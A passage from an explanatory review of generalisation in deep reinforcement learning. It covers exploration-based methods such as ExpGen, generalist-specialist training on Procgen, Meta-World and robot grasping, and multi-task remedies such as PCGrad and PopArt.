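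One experiment tested whether memory alone would help, as Ghosh and colleagues' theory might suggest. An agent with memory trained on 128 mazes in which the walls and the cheese were hidden, so it saw only its own position. It reached the cheese in 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. The agent had apparently learned to recognise each training maze from which of its moves succeeded or failed, and then followed the route it remembered. An agent with memory can explore an unfamiliar maze sensibly, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so.

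The experiment is also evidence against the common remedy of making the network ignore irrelevant details such as colours. The agent saw almost no details that could mislead it but still memorised the mazes.

Zisselman and colleagues then trained an agent with memory to explore instead of collecting reward. At each step, it earned

$$r_t=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{\text{near}}\rVert$$

where *s*_*t* is a shrunken version of the current image and *s*_*t*^near is the second most similar image from earlier in the same episode. The agent earns more by reaching places that look unlike those it has already visited. After training on 200 levels, its score fell by 1.7% on new levels in Maze, 8.5% in Jumper and 4.3% in Miner. For agents that trained on the games' own rewards, the drops were 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. The intuition is that a route to the cheese suits only one maze, whereas a habit such as following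 the wall works in all of them.

ExpGen combines this explorer with ten ordinary PPO policies. When enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it follows the explorer for a random number of steps, which may bring it to a place where the ten agree again. The table compares variants on Maze after 25 million steps, with ten runs each.

| Agent | 200 training mazes | New mazes |
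|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ten policies, random action when they disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

All five agents nearly mastered the training mazes, so their scores on new mazes differ almost entirely because of how they handled unfamiliar levels. Exploring purposefully when uncertain helped much more than acting randomly. This is good evidence that the epistemic POMDP explains why agents fail on new mazes, because ExpGen's ten policies are ordinary PPO agents trained on the same 200 levels. In Heist, ExpGen scored 7.4 on new levels, compared with 2.4 for PPO.

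ExpGen's success does not extend to most other games. In Plunder and Leaper, it scored slightly lower than PPO. In BigFish it scored 6.0, while IDAAC, a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant features, scored 18.5. When IDAAC agents replaced ExpGen's ten PPO agents, the combination still scored 18.5 in BigFish and scored 7.8 in Maze, so the two methods seem to address different weaknesses. Zisselman and colleagues also chose how many policies had to agree separately for each game. In five games the threshold was one out of ten, so the explorer presumably hardly ever took over.

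Exploration can also be risky. A mouse in a maze can turn back from a dead end, but a robot may not be able to undo a mistake. Zisselman and colleagues suggest checking that an action is safe before using it to explore.

### Work since 2025

The same idea works for agents that learn by imitation. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play 200 levels of Maze and Heist while seeing only the area around their character. These players had to search, and their Maze episodes took 52 steps on average, against 29 for players who saw everything. The researchers then trained a network with memory to copy each group. Both networks saw the full image, so they differed only in the behaviour they copied. They did about equally well on the training levels, but the network that copied the players with the limited view did better on new ones. The difference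 remained when the other network got extra demonstrations to match the total number of steps.

Hiding information from the demonstrator also helped a real robot arm insert pegs of new shapes into matching holes. A person operated the arm through its cameras, and in one condition a program masked the shape of the hole. After training on a square and a star, the robot that copied the operator who could see the shape inserted a plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an elliptical one in 17%. The robot that copied the operator who could not see it succeeded in 100% and 96%. Each figure is based on 24 attempts. In this experiment, masking also helped the robot learn the training tasks, raising success on the training shapes from about 70% to 96%.

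A bound in the same work suggests why. Apart from errors that come from the demonstrators and from imperfect copying, the loss on new tasks grows with

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where *m* is the number of demonstrated tasks and *I* measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on knowing which task it is. By this formula, halving *I* is worth as much as doubling the number of tasks. This only works if the demonstrator can still complete the task. When the researchers added heavy noise to the operator's view instead of a mask, the operator succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot that copied those attempts did worse on the training shapes than one trained with no blindfold.

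Agents can also generalise better from the same training levels without exploring at test time. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train an agent as usual, then train several new networks to copy it on as much varied data from the training environments as possible. Together, these networks can generalise significantly better than the agent they copied. The copies learned only from the training levels, so a lack of information in those levels can't explain all of the original agent's failures on new ones.

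*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets aside some environments for validation and uses the agent's results there to adjust its training reward. This gives the agent a signal about unfamiliar environments, which ordinary training lacks, but requires extra environments.

Changing the network still works better in some games. The sparse network of Horsch and colleagues scored 11.0 on new Dodgeball levels after 25 million training steps. With the same amount of training, ExpGen scored 2.9, and no other method that Zisselman and colleagues compared scored above 4.2. In Maze, ExpGen did better, scoring 8.3 to the sparse network's 5.4. The scores come from separate experiments, but differences this large suggest that Dodgeball agents mostly misread what they see, while Maze agents mostly lack a good way to act when unsure.

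### When the training score is poor too

The epistemic POMDP applies only to an agent that has already learned its training levels. A level that the agent has played thousands of times holds no hidden rules, so uncertainty about unseen levels should not lower its score there. In BigFish, IDAAC scored 21.8 on training levels and 18.5 on new ones, out of a possible 40. It therefore fell about 18 points short on levels it knew and lost only about 3 more on new ones. Better handling of uncertainty could recover little more than those 3 points.

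A policy that works everywhere can score lower on the training levels. The robot that looks through windows succeeds in only 95% of its training zoos, and *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents able to transfer between similar environments are often suboptimal in each one. But standard PPO maximises the return on the training levels, and nothing in that objective makes it trade training reward for caution. If it scores far below specialists on the same levels, it has failed at its own objective.

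Another possible explanation is that the agent cannot tell its training variations apart. This could have happened with ManiSkill's cabinets, whose shapes the agent's input barely revealed. That would be ordinary partial observability, caused by missing sensor information rather than too few training levels. It also cannot be the general explanation, because in Meta-World the agent receives the task's code and the goal's position, and the best of the methods that McLean and colleagues reran still failed about a third of the time on the 50 tasks it had trained on.

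The theory also does not cover how the training score changes with the number of levels. More levels should reduce uncertainty and so raise the score on new levels, as they did in CoinRun-Platforms. But the training score also rose once the training set was large enough.

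## Why does a single agent stop improving even on its own training levels?

An agent training on 1,000 levels has to divide its time among them, so it may score badly on those levels simply because it has had too little practice on each. Jia and colleagues controlled for this by giving every level the same amount of practice, however many levels each agent had to learn.

### The same 256 levels, shared among one agent or many

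One experiment compared four ways of training agents on 256 levels of BigFish and 256 levels of StarPilot, a space-shooting game. In the first, a single agent trained on all 256 levels of a game. In the others, the levels were split at random into groups of 64, 16 or 4, and a separate agent trained on each group. Each arrangement had a total of 200 million PPO steps, divided equally among its agents.

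| Levels per agent | Number of agents | Steps per agent | Steps per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 200 million | about 780,000 |
| 64 | 4 | 50 million | about 780,000 |
| 16 | 16 | 12.5 million | about 780,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 3.1 million | about 780,000 |

All the agents started from scratch with the same network design. The generalist improved fastest at first, but then its curve flattened and the specialists finished higher.

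The levels therefore allow higher returns than the generalist reached, without extra practice or a larger network. But this does not make the specialists better players in general, because Jia and colleagues scored each one only on its own levels, and an agent with four levels can memorise them. The comparison also has a flaw, because the number of levels was not the only thing that changed. The agents with 4 or 16 levels collected their data from 16 parallel copies of the game instead of 64, because agents with few levels learned a little faster that way.

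When the average return plateaus, the agent's performance still differs widely between levels. Jia and colleagues looked at the BigFish generalist's return on each level at four points in training. When the average stalled, the agent was doing well on most levels and making slow or no progress on the rest. They found the same pattern in most of the Procgen games they studied. The exception was Plunder, where PPO struggled on a majority of levels. In Meta-World, too, the generalist always did extremely badly on some tasks after the first phase of learning.

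### Forgetting some levels and ignoring a signal

Jia and colleagues explain the fast start by pointing out that variations often begin alike and differ only later. To push any chair, a robot first has to find it and drive up to it. A generalist learns this shared part quickly because practice with one chair helps with all the others. Once the robot touches the chair, the right movements depend on the chair's shape and on how its parts connect. Jia and colleagues propose two reasons why the generalist then gets stuck.

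One reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. All the levels share the same weights, so an update that helps on one level can undo what the agent learned on another. As the agent gets further into its levels, it meets more diverse situations, and the policy and the critic have to stay accurate on all of them at once. Jia and colleagues ran no experiment to isolate this effect because they considered it already well known.

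They did construct an example for the other cause, which they named *catastrophic ignorance*. The agent starts at the left end of a long corridor that opens into five branches, like the bristles of a brush, with a possible goal in each. At the start of each episode, the environment picks a goal at random and gives the agent a number *c* between 0 and 1 that identifies it. A value up to 0.2 means the first goal, a value between 0.2 and 0.4 the second, and so on. The agent also receives its position and velocity, and its action sets its velocity. The reward at each step is roughly the negative of the remaining distance to the goal along the corridors.

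A PPO agent quickly learned to move right, which is correct for every goal. It kept moving right after the corridor branched, so it always reached the middle goal, whatever *c* was. The environment picks each goal equally often, so the middle goal is correct in only about one episode in five. The agent needed a very large amount of further experience to learn to use *c*.

The agent failed to use information that it could observe throughout. In the corridor, *c* makes no difference to the best action, so early training doesn't teach the network to use it. By the time *c* matters, the agent already strongly favors moving right, and it has to discover that a different branch gives a reward only when *c* has a particular value.

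Jia and colleagues solved this by training five specialists, one per goal, starting from the stuck generalist's weights. Each specialist's goal never moved, so it could succeed without using *c*, and 500,000 training steps were enough. The researchers then recorded the specialists' successful routes along with the value of *c* in each episode. In the combined recordings, different values of *c* go with different branches, so the generalist no longer had to find the routes and only had to learn which one to take for each value. With another million steps of training on the recordings and its own experience, it improved past the plateau in all five runs.

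The maze shows that ignorance can cause a plateau, but it is a poor model of Procgen, where the agent receives no number that identifies the level. The equivalent in BigFish would be a visual detail that matters only late in an episode, and Jia and colleagues did not look for one. Their results are also consistent with other causes. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) traces some plateaus to PPO updates that are too large or too noisy.

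### Generalist-specialist learning, step by step

Jia and colleagues turned the remedy from the maze into a general procedure, *generalist-specialist learning* (GSL). With PPO on Procgen it works as follows:

1. Train a generalist on all 1,024 levels until its return stops rising.
2. Find the 300 levels on which it does worst, and train it for about 3.3 million more steps on those alone.
3. Copy its weights into 75 specialists, give each of them four of the 300 levels, and train each one for about 260,000 steps.
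4. Record demonstrations from the best version of each specialist on its own levels. Also record the generalist on the 724 levels that it already handles reasonably well.
5. Resume training the generalist on all 1,024 levels for about 820,000 steps, now with an extra incentive to act as in the demonstrations.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 together take about 24 million timesteps, roughly a quarter of the 100 million in a full Procgen run.

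The first step needs a rule for deciding when the return has stopped rising. Jia and colleagues smooth the training curve and declare a plateau at epoch *t* if

$$R_t+\varepsilon\;\ge\;R_{t'}\quad\text{for every } t' \text{ from } t+1 \text{ to } t+W$$

where *R*_*t* is the smoothed return, ε a small margin and *W* the number of later epochs to check. On Procgen, *W* is 600 epochs of 16,384 steps each, so the return has to stay flat for almost 10 million steps. The rule skips the first 15% of training, where a slow start can look like a plateau, and the last 15%, where too little of the budget would remain for the other steps.

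When Jia and colleagues launched specialists while the BigFish generalist was still improving quickly, training needed more data overall. Specialists trained from scratch did worst. Once the generalist had plateaued, launching later worked about as well, and moving the launch by 5% of the total budget in either direction made little difference. A very late launch wastes training steps and can leave the generalist so confident in its choices that they are hard to change with demonstrations.

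In the last step, the generalist learns with *demonstration-augmented policy gradient* (DAPG), which adds a term for the demonstrations to PPO's usual loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)-\omega\,\hat{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of demonstrations, π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the generalist's probability of taking the demonstrated action, and ω is 0.5. *Â* is the largest *advantage* in the generalist's own fresh data. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. Minimising the loss makes the demonstrated actions more probable, while the PPO term still reinforces actions that work when the generalist itself plays.

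The original version of DAPG uses the logarithm of the probability. Jia and colleagues found that the plain probability made training much more stable on some tasks. One likely reason is that the logarithm produces a much larger gradient when the generalist gives the demonstrated action a low probability. At a probability of 1%, the gradient towards that action is about 100 times larger with the logarithm than with the plain probability. With 75 specialists whose demonstrations may conflict, the smaller gradient does less damage.

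### What the specialists added

Jia and colleagues tested GSL on the seven Procgen games in which PPO was furthest from a good score. PPO came close to a perfect score in the other nine within 100 million steps, so an agent trained on 1,024 levels does not always plateau. The table gives average returns over five runs on the training levels and on 1,000 new ones.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | GSL, training levels | GSL, new levels |
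|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 24.6 | 24.3 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| BossFight | 8.6 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| Chaser | 8.5 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| Dodgeball | 13.7 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.1 |
| FruitBot | 30.1 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| Plunder | 10.5 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| StarPilot | 39.4 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 48.7 |

PPO's generalisation gap was small in all seven games. In BigFish, PPO missed 15.4 of the 40 possible points on its training levels and lost another 0.3 on new ones, so almost all of its shortfall on new levels came from failing to learn the training levels. GSL reduced the training shortfall to 8.9 points, and nearly all of the improvement carried over to new levels.

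The merged generalist has the same network as the PPO baseline, and it scored 31.1 after the demonstrations, compared with 24.6 before them. So in these games, the network could represent a better policy than the one PPO plateaued at.

The size of the plateau also depended on the algorithm. Jia and colleagues repeated the test on two games with phasic policy gradient (PPG), an extension of PPO that trains the value function in an additional phase. On the BigFish training levels, PPG alone reached 29.4, a gain over PPO about three quarters as large as the gain from adding GSL to PPO. GSL with PPG reached 33.5. In BossFight, PPG was already near the top with 11.3, and GSL raised this only to 11.9. The specialists therefore add less when the base algorithm is better.

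On Meta-World, Jia and colleagues trained one specialist for each task on which the generalist's success rate was below 50% in MT10 or below 20% in MT50. GSL raised the success rate from 58.4% to 77.5% on MT10 and from 31.1% to 43.5% on MT50. Both are below the 85% and 66% that McLean and colleagues later measured for soft modularisation. Some of the remaining failures may be due to short training, since the MT50 runs had 40 million steps in all, or 800,000 per task. The policy network also had only two hidden layers of 32 units.

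The ManiSkill result does not support the method. Jia and colleagues used a reduced PushChair task with eight chairs, and they replaced PPO with SAC and DAPG with *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as a demonstration. The average return rose from −2,970 to −2,780 over three runs, with standard deviations of 2,700 and 2,300. The paper lists this among the successes, but the improvement of 190 is far smaller than either standard deviation.

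The gains on Procgen and Meta-World are good evidence that a generalist agent that has stopped improving can learn more from the same levels. They are weaker evidence of why it stopped, because demonstrations would help whether the agent had forgotten some levels, ignored a relevant detail, never found the reward on its worst levels, or been repeatedly set back by noisy updates.

### Why copying the specialists was not enough

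The simplest way to merge specialists is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network on recordings to predict the demonstrated action in each situation. The network never plays during training. Jia and colleagues tried this on BigFish with the same 75 specialists.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO generalist | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| GSL with behaviour cloning | 25.3 | 22.1 |
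| GSL with DAPG | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Behaviour cloning barely improved the training score and lowered the score on new levels. Jia and colleagues suggest that the specialists' actions conflicted. Suppose a large fish approaches and there is room to escape above and below it. One specialist may always go up and another always down, and both do well. A network that copies both learns to do each half the time, and may switch direction partway through. The problem is worse for a robot whose actions are numbers. If one specialist's action is +1 and the other's is −1, a network trained to minimise the squared error learns to output 0, so the robot goes straight ahead.

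Recordings also cover only the situations the specialists reached. Once the copying network makes a mistake, it may be in a situation no specialist reached, with no example of how to recover. With DAPG, the generalist keeps playing, so it gathers data in those situations, and the game's reward reinforces whichever of two conflicting actions works better for it.

An older method, divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning, avoids contradictions by penalising specialists for diverging from one another. It compares every pair of specialists, which means 2,775 comparisons for 75 specialists. Jia and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so it is unknown whether behaviour cloning would have worked with specialists that had been kept similar.

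*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) reports a similar loss on a much larger model, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. When the model was paired with a specialist that took over during the critical phase of the task, the robot always succeeded. After the researchers fine-tuned the large model on ten of the specialist's recordings, it succeeded alone in only 18 of 30 trials. It had copied the specialist's jitter along with its useful corrections, and it reached situations the recordings did not cover. Ten recordings are very few, though, and a larger set might have prevented some of this.

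### Can more levels both help and hurt?

Specialists trained on four levels end with higher scores than an agent trained on 256. This seems to contradict the original Procgen study, in which Cobbe and colleagues found that training scores in many games rose once the training set passed a certain size. Most of the difference comes from how the two experiments were designed.

| | Cobbe and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
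|---|---|---|
| Levels per agent | 100 to 100,000 | 4 to 256 |
| Steps per agent | 200 million for every agent | 3.1 million to 200 million |
| Steps per level | 2 million down to 2,000 | About 780,000 throughout |
| Levels behind each score | A different number for each agent | The same 256 for every arrangement |
| Training score as levels per agent increase | Rises in many games past a certain size | Falls |

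The two groups tested numbers of levels that barely overlap. Jia and colleagues compared small sets of levels, which an agent can learn one by one. Cobbe and colleagues found that the training score rises with much larger sets, and the implicit curriculum may explain this. In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score began to recover only beyond 1,600 levels, so a study that stopped at 256 would have shown only the fall.

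Specialists do not always outperform generalists. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent trained on unlimited levels finished ahead of the one trained on only 100, and the PPO agents trained from scratch on a single hard Procgen level never found any reward. GSL avoids this problem by starting its specialists from a generalist that already plays passably.

Neither study shows whether specialists would still beat a generalist trained on 100,000 levels. At the 780,000 steps per level that Jia and colleagues used, training on that many levels would take 78 billion steps. Mu and colleagues saw success drop as they added ManiSkill cabinets, but it may likewise rise again with many more cabinets, which nobody has measured.

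### Specialists in robotics

Robotics researchers have since used specialists on a larger scale. In *UniDexGrasp++* (Wan, Geng and colleagues, 2023), a simulated hand with 24 motors has to pick up any of more than 3,000 objects, each lying on a tabletop in a random position. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of agents that receive the object's exact position and movement.

| Method | Training objects | New objects of familiar kinds | New kinds of objects |
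|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.3 | 20.9 | 17.2 |
| GSL | 57.3 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| Earlier system, which adds objects gradually | 79.4 | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| Wan and colleagues | 87.9 | 84.3 | 83.1 |

PPO again failed mostly on its training objects. GSL more than doubled PPO's success rate, but it did worse than a system that used no specialists and gradually added objects to the training set.

Wan and colleagues began with their own gradual build-up and then changed the specialist stage in three ways. They grouped the tasks by the shape and pose of the object, so each of the 20 specialists got similar tasks. They repeated the cycle of copying, specialising and merging until a round added less than half a percentage point. They merged the specialists with *DAgger*, an imitation method in which the student acts and the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the student reaches. Ordinary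 DAgger trains only an actor, but they also trained a critic during the merge because the next round of specialists needs one to continue with PPO.

Most of the improvement over PPO came from the gradual build-up, which raised the first generalist's success rate from 30.5% to 82.7%. Once the generalist was well trained, specialists added about five points. Repeated rounds of specialists raised the success rate to 84.0%, and grouping by shape raised it to 87.9%.

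The choice of merging method mattered far more. With everything else equal, the generalist succeeded 12.4% of the time with behaviour cloning, 30.7% with GAIL, 61.4% with DAPG and 87.9% with DAgger. DAgger had an advantage in this comparison because it could query the specialists in any situation, while the other three methods had only recordings of the specialists' behaviour.

Adding specialists did not always help either. For the camera-based version of the hand, the success rate was 80.3% with 10 specialists, 85.4% with 20 and 77.2% with 50. Wan and colleagues describe how two nearly identical objects can be assigned to different specialists. If those specialists grip the objects differently, the generalist gets conflicting instructions for what looks like the same task, which could contribute to the drop. Starting all the specialists from one good generalist should reduce such conflicts.

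*UniDex-ViTac* (Lee, Heo and Yang, 2026) compared a single agent with specialists under nearly equal conditions. A robot arm with a four-fingered hand had to lift ten household objects by following motions taken from videos of people. Ten PPO specialists, each trained for 1,000 rounds of updates, averaged 94.3%. One PPO agent with the same network settings, inputs and rewards, trained on all ten objects for 10,000 rounds, ended at 56.0%. The inputs included the object's mass and pose but not its shape, so the single agent may have had trouble telling the objects apart, as may have happened with ManiSkill's cabinets.

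A generalist trained on 10,000 of the specialists' recordings reached 68.3%, better than the single PPO agent but 26 points below the specialists. It did almost as well as the specialists on the power drill (94.0% against 99.4%) and far worse on the mug (48.0% against 94.8%). Merging accounts for only part of this loss, because the generalist also had to work from a point cloud and touch sensors, without the exact object data and reference motions that the specialists had. Training the ten specialists and recording their attempts took about two days on one graphics card.

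Merging specialists into one policy need not reduce performance. *COMPASS* (2025) trained specialists to steer robots with different bodies and combined them into one policy that performed about as well as they did, and sometimes better. *HOTICE* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to carry objects through cluttered rooms, uses DAgger to merge teachers for separate scenes into one policy, then continues training it with PPO. The final stage of GSL also combines imitation with further trial and error.

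DAgger needs more computation as the number of specialists grows, because the generalist has to keep acting in the simulator and querying them. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), which has one specialist for each reference motion and its variants, therefore uses behaviour cloning on successful recordings. *DexterityGen* (2025) also trains one policy per task to convergence and learns from recordings, deleting the last two seconds of any attempt that ends with the robot dropping the object.

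Another option is to keep the policies separate. Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, trained robots to tidy simulated apartments with a separate policy for many combinations of task, skill and object. A planner picks the policy based on which object comes next. Policies for single objects did better than policies for all objects when the robot had to pick up many different shapes or place things in a tight space such as a fridge. The experiments required 150 policies, counting three repetitions of each, and 1.83 billion simulation steps. With this approach, the robot has no policy for an object outside its list.

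Some recent work produces good generalists without training specialists. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) trains a single PPO policy to grasp objects by starting episodes with the hand almost in position, then gradually moving the starting point further back. It keeps the earlier starting positions in training so that the policy continues to practise what it has learned. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pretrained robot policy and improves it on many tasks at once. Methods that used a learned critic prevented forgetting and improved the policy on tasks outside the training set as the number of training tasks grew. Fine-tuning the policy on its own successful attempts, without a critic, was much less effective.

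## Do the variations interfere with one another inside the network?

Jia and colleagues suspected that their generalist stalled partly because learning one level undid what it had learned on others, but they did not test the idea. Other researchers have looked for interference inside the network and proposed several forms of it. Updates for different tasks may cancel out, or tasks with large rewards may dominate training. A network that both chooses actions and predicts returns may do one job at the expense of the other. A network may also gradually lose its ability to learn. Each explanation comes with a remedy, and how well the remedy works is often the best evidence for the explanation.

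### Updates that point in opposing directions

A neural network learns through small changes to its weights. For each task, the training program can calculate a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction of change that improves the task fastest. (Textbooks usually define the gradient of a loss, which points the opposite way, but the argument is the same.) The gradients of two tasks *conflict* if their dot product is negative:

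$$g_1\cdot g_2<0$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, a small step along one task's gradient makes the other task worse.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients up. Their method, PCGrad, compares each task's gradient with those of the other tasks in random order. Whenever *g*_*i* conflicts with *g*_*j*, it makes the replacement

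$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

which removes the part of *g*_*i* that points against *g*_*j*. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

Take a network with only two weights, where two tasks have gradients *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Plain training adds them and gets (0, 1). PCGrad first changes *g*₁ to (0.5, 0.5) and *g*₂ to (0, 1), then adds them to get (0.5, 1.5). For a very small step, each task improves in proportion to the dot product of the step and that task's gradient.

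| Method | Combined update | Improvement on task 1 | Improvement on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

The plain sum doesn't improve task 1, while PCGrad improves both tasks. But PCGrad's step is about 1.6 times as long. If both steps had the same length, the plain sum would improve the two tasks' total by 1 and PCGrad would improve it by 0.95. The plain sum always does better in this comparison because it points in the direction that improves the total fastest.

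Yu and colleagues accept this and say that conflict does no harm on its own. They expect harm when it occurs together with two other conditions, and they call the three the "tragic triad". One condition is that some gradients are much larger than others, so one task dominates the sum. The other is high curvature, meaning the slope changes quickly as the weights move. A step of ordinary size then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other tasks more, than the gradients predict.

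Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad with SAC on Meta-World. The combined method solved all ten MT10 tasks and about 70% of the MT50 tasks, while SAC alone learned less than half of the tasks in either set. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more steps on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. They also measured the triad while an agent learned two tasks, reaching a point and pressing a button. Curvature was high throughout, and the other two conditions usually held until the agent began to solve the second task. These measurements are weak evidence about MT50 because they cover only two tasks and the first 100 iterations of training.

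When McLean and colleagues reran PCGrad on MT10, it scored below its published result, but it and soft modularisation were still the two best of the five methods they tested there.

PCGrad also has theoretical weaknesses. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes the rival method CAGrad, points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its results depend on the random order of the corrections. PCGrad can also stop too early. If *g*₁ = (2, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 0), a step along their sum, (1, 0), would still improve the total, but PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients calculated from random batches are almost never exactly opposed.

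### Did plain training get a fair test?

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, suspected that researchers had compared the specialised methods with a weak baseline. "Unitary scalarization" is their term for adding up the losses of all tasks. They trained SAC this way on MT10 and MT50 with three standard stabilising measures: a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights in the actor, and better reward normalisation. An earlier program had rescaled each reward with a moving average before storing it, so nearly identical experiences could be stored with very different rewards. Kurin and colleagues stored raw rewards and rescaled them only when drawing a batch.

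With these changes, none of the specialised methods did significantly better than the plain sum on either set of tasks, though PCGrad's average was slightly higher on MT50. The plain sum took much less computation because it needs one backward pass through the network per update, while PCGrad needs one per task. An MT50 run took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues reported each method's best score during training, which tends to overstate success rates, but they did so for every method.

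They also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to multiplying each task's gradient by a weight of at least 1 and adding the results. In the two-weight example, PCGrad's update (0.5, 1.5) equals 2*g*₁ + 1.5*g*₂. The gap between the two multipliers grows if task 2's gradient is ten times as large, (−10, 10). The plain sum is then (−9, 10), which makes task 1 worse. PCGrad gives (0.5, 10.5), which equals 11*g*₁ + 1.05*g*₂. This helps task 1 because the smaller gradient gets about ten times as much weight as the larger one.

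Yu and colleagues found that the agent did much worse than with full PCGrad when they kept the direction of the plain sum of the task gradients and took only the step length from PCGrad. This result is compatible with the reweighting account, despite seeming to be evidence against it, because giving the tasks different weights also changes the direction of the sum.

With more than two tasks, the random order makes PCGrad's weights random too. Kurin and colleagues suggest that PCGrad and similar methods work mainly by reducing overfitting, partly through this randomness. Their evidence comes from image labelling, where the plain sum overfitted sooner than the specialised methods. This explanation is weaker for Meta-World, where the test tasks are the training tasks. For MT50, they also guess that PCGrad's weights reduce the differences in scale between the tasks' returns.

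Gradients can also conflict without any variation in the environment. A robot's reward is often a sum of terms, such as one for speed and one for saving energy, and *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) applies a version of PCGrad to conflicts between the terms of a single task. Conflict measured in a generalist may therefore not come from its variations.

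### Tasks with larger returns dominate the updates

Suppose that one task has a return of about 1,200 and another a return of about 10, and that the critic's predictions are 10% off for both. The errors are 120 and 1. If *v* is the critic's prediction and *G* the return, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta (v-G)^2 = 2\,(v-G)\,\nabla_\theta v$$

If the last factor is similar for both tasks, the first task changes the shared weights 120 times as much as the second, even though the critic's relative error is the same on both. The first task still has the larger gradient after the critic's error on it has shrunk to 0.1%, or 1.2 points. The actor has the same problem because its update is proportional to how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted.

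Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that the size of an update depends on how large a task's rewards are, how often they arrive and how well the agent already plays. A common fix for Atari games is to clip each reward to a small range. Clipping changes the goal, because the agent then learns to collect many rewards instead of large ones. Tasks with frequent rewards also still have larger returns than tasks with rare ones. Researchers cannot choose a fixed scale in advance either, because returns grow as the agent improves.

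PopArt instead keeps a running mean μ_*i* and standard deviation σ_*i* of the returns for each task *i*. The critic has one output *n*_*i* per task, which predicts the normalised return, and the actual prediction is

$$v_i = \sigma_i\, n_i + \mu_i$$

Both the actor and the critic learn from the normalised error (*G* − μ_*i*)/σ_*i* − *n*_*i*. If the standard deviations in the example are 600 and 5, the errors of 120 and 1 both become 0.2.

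However, every prediction would shift whenever μ_*i* or σ_*i* changed, so PopArt adjusts the critic's last layer at the same moment to keep the predictions the same. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the normalised output is 0.4, so the critic predicts a return of 12. If μ rises to 20 and σ to 10, PopArt changes the last layer so that the output becomes −0.8, and the prediction is still −0.8 × 10 + 20 = 12. Only the critic uses the task number, and only during training, so the trained policy can play without being told which task it faces.

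Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games at once. The table gives the median score across the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play.

| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, the network without PopArt learned nothing on at least half of the games. The running mean exceeded 2,500 in one game and never passed 15 in another, which confirms the imbalance between games. Hessel and colleagues also tested a network with a separate critic output for each game but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network, so PopArt's gain does not come from the extra outputs.

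An agent that clears some levels of a game and dies early on others gets very different returns from them. This imbalance is probably smaller in Procgen than in Atari, because levels of a single game usually share the same rewards. In a procedurally generated game of capture the flag, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports consistently higher rewards with PopArt on both training and test levels. The experiment did not show how much of the gain came from correcting the imbalance between levels and how much from the general benefit of keeping returns at a steady scale.

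### One network for acting and predicting

Agents that learn from images often use one network for both the actor and the critic, with separate outputs at the end. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes agents memorise, because predicting the return requires details of a level that are useless for choosing actions.

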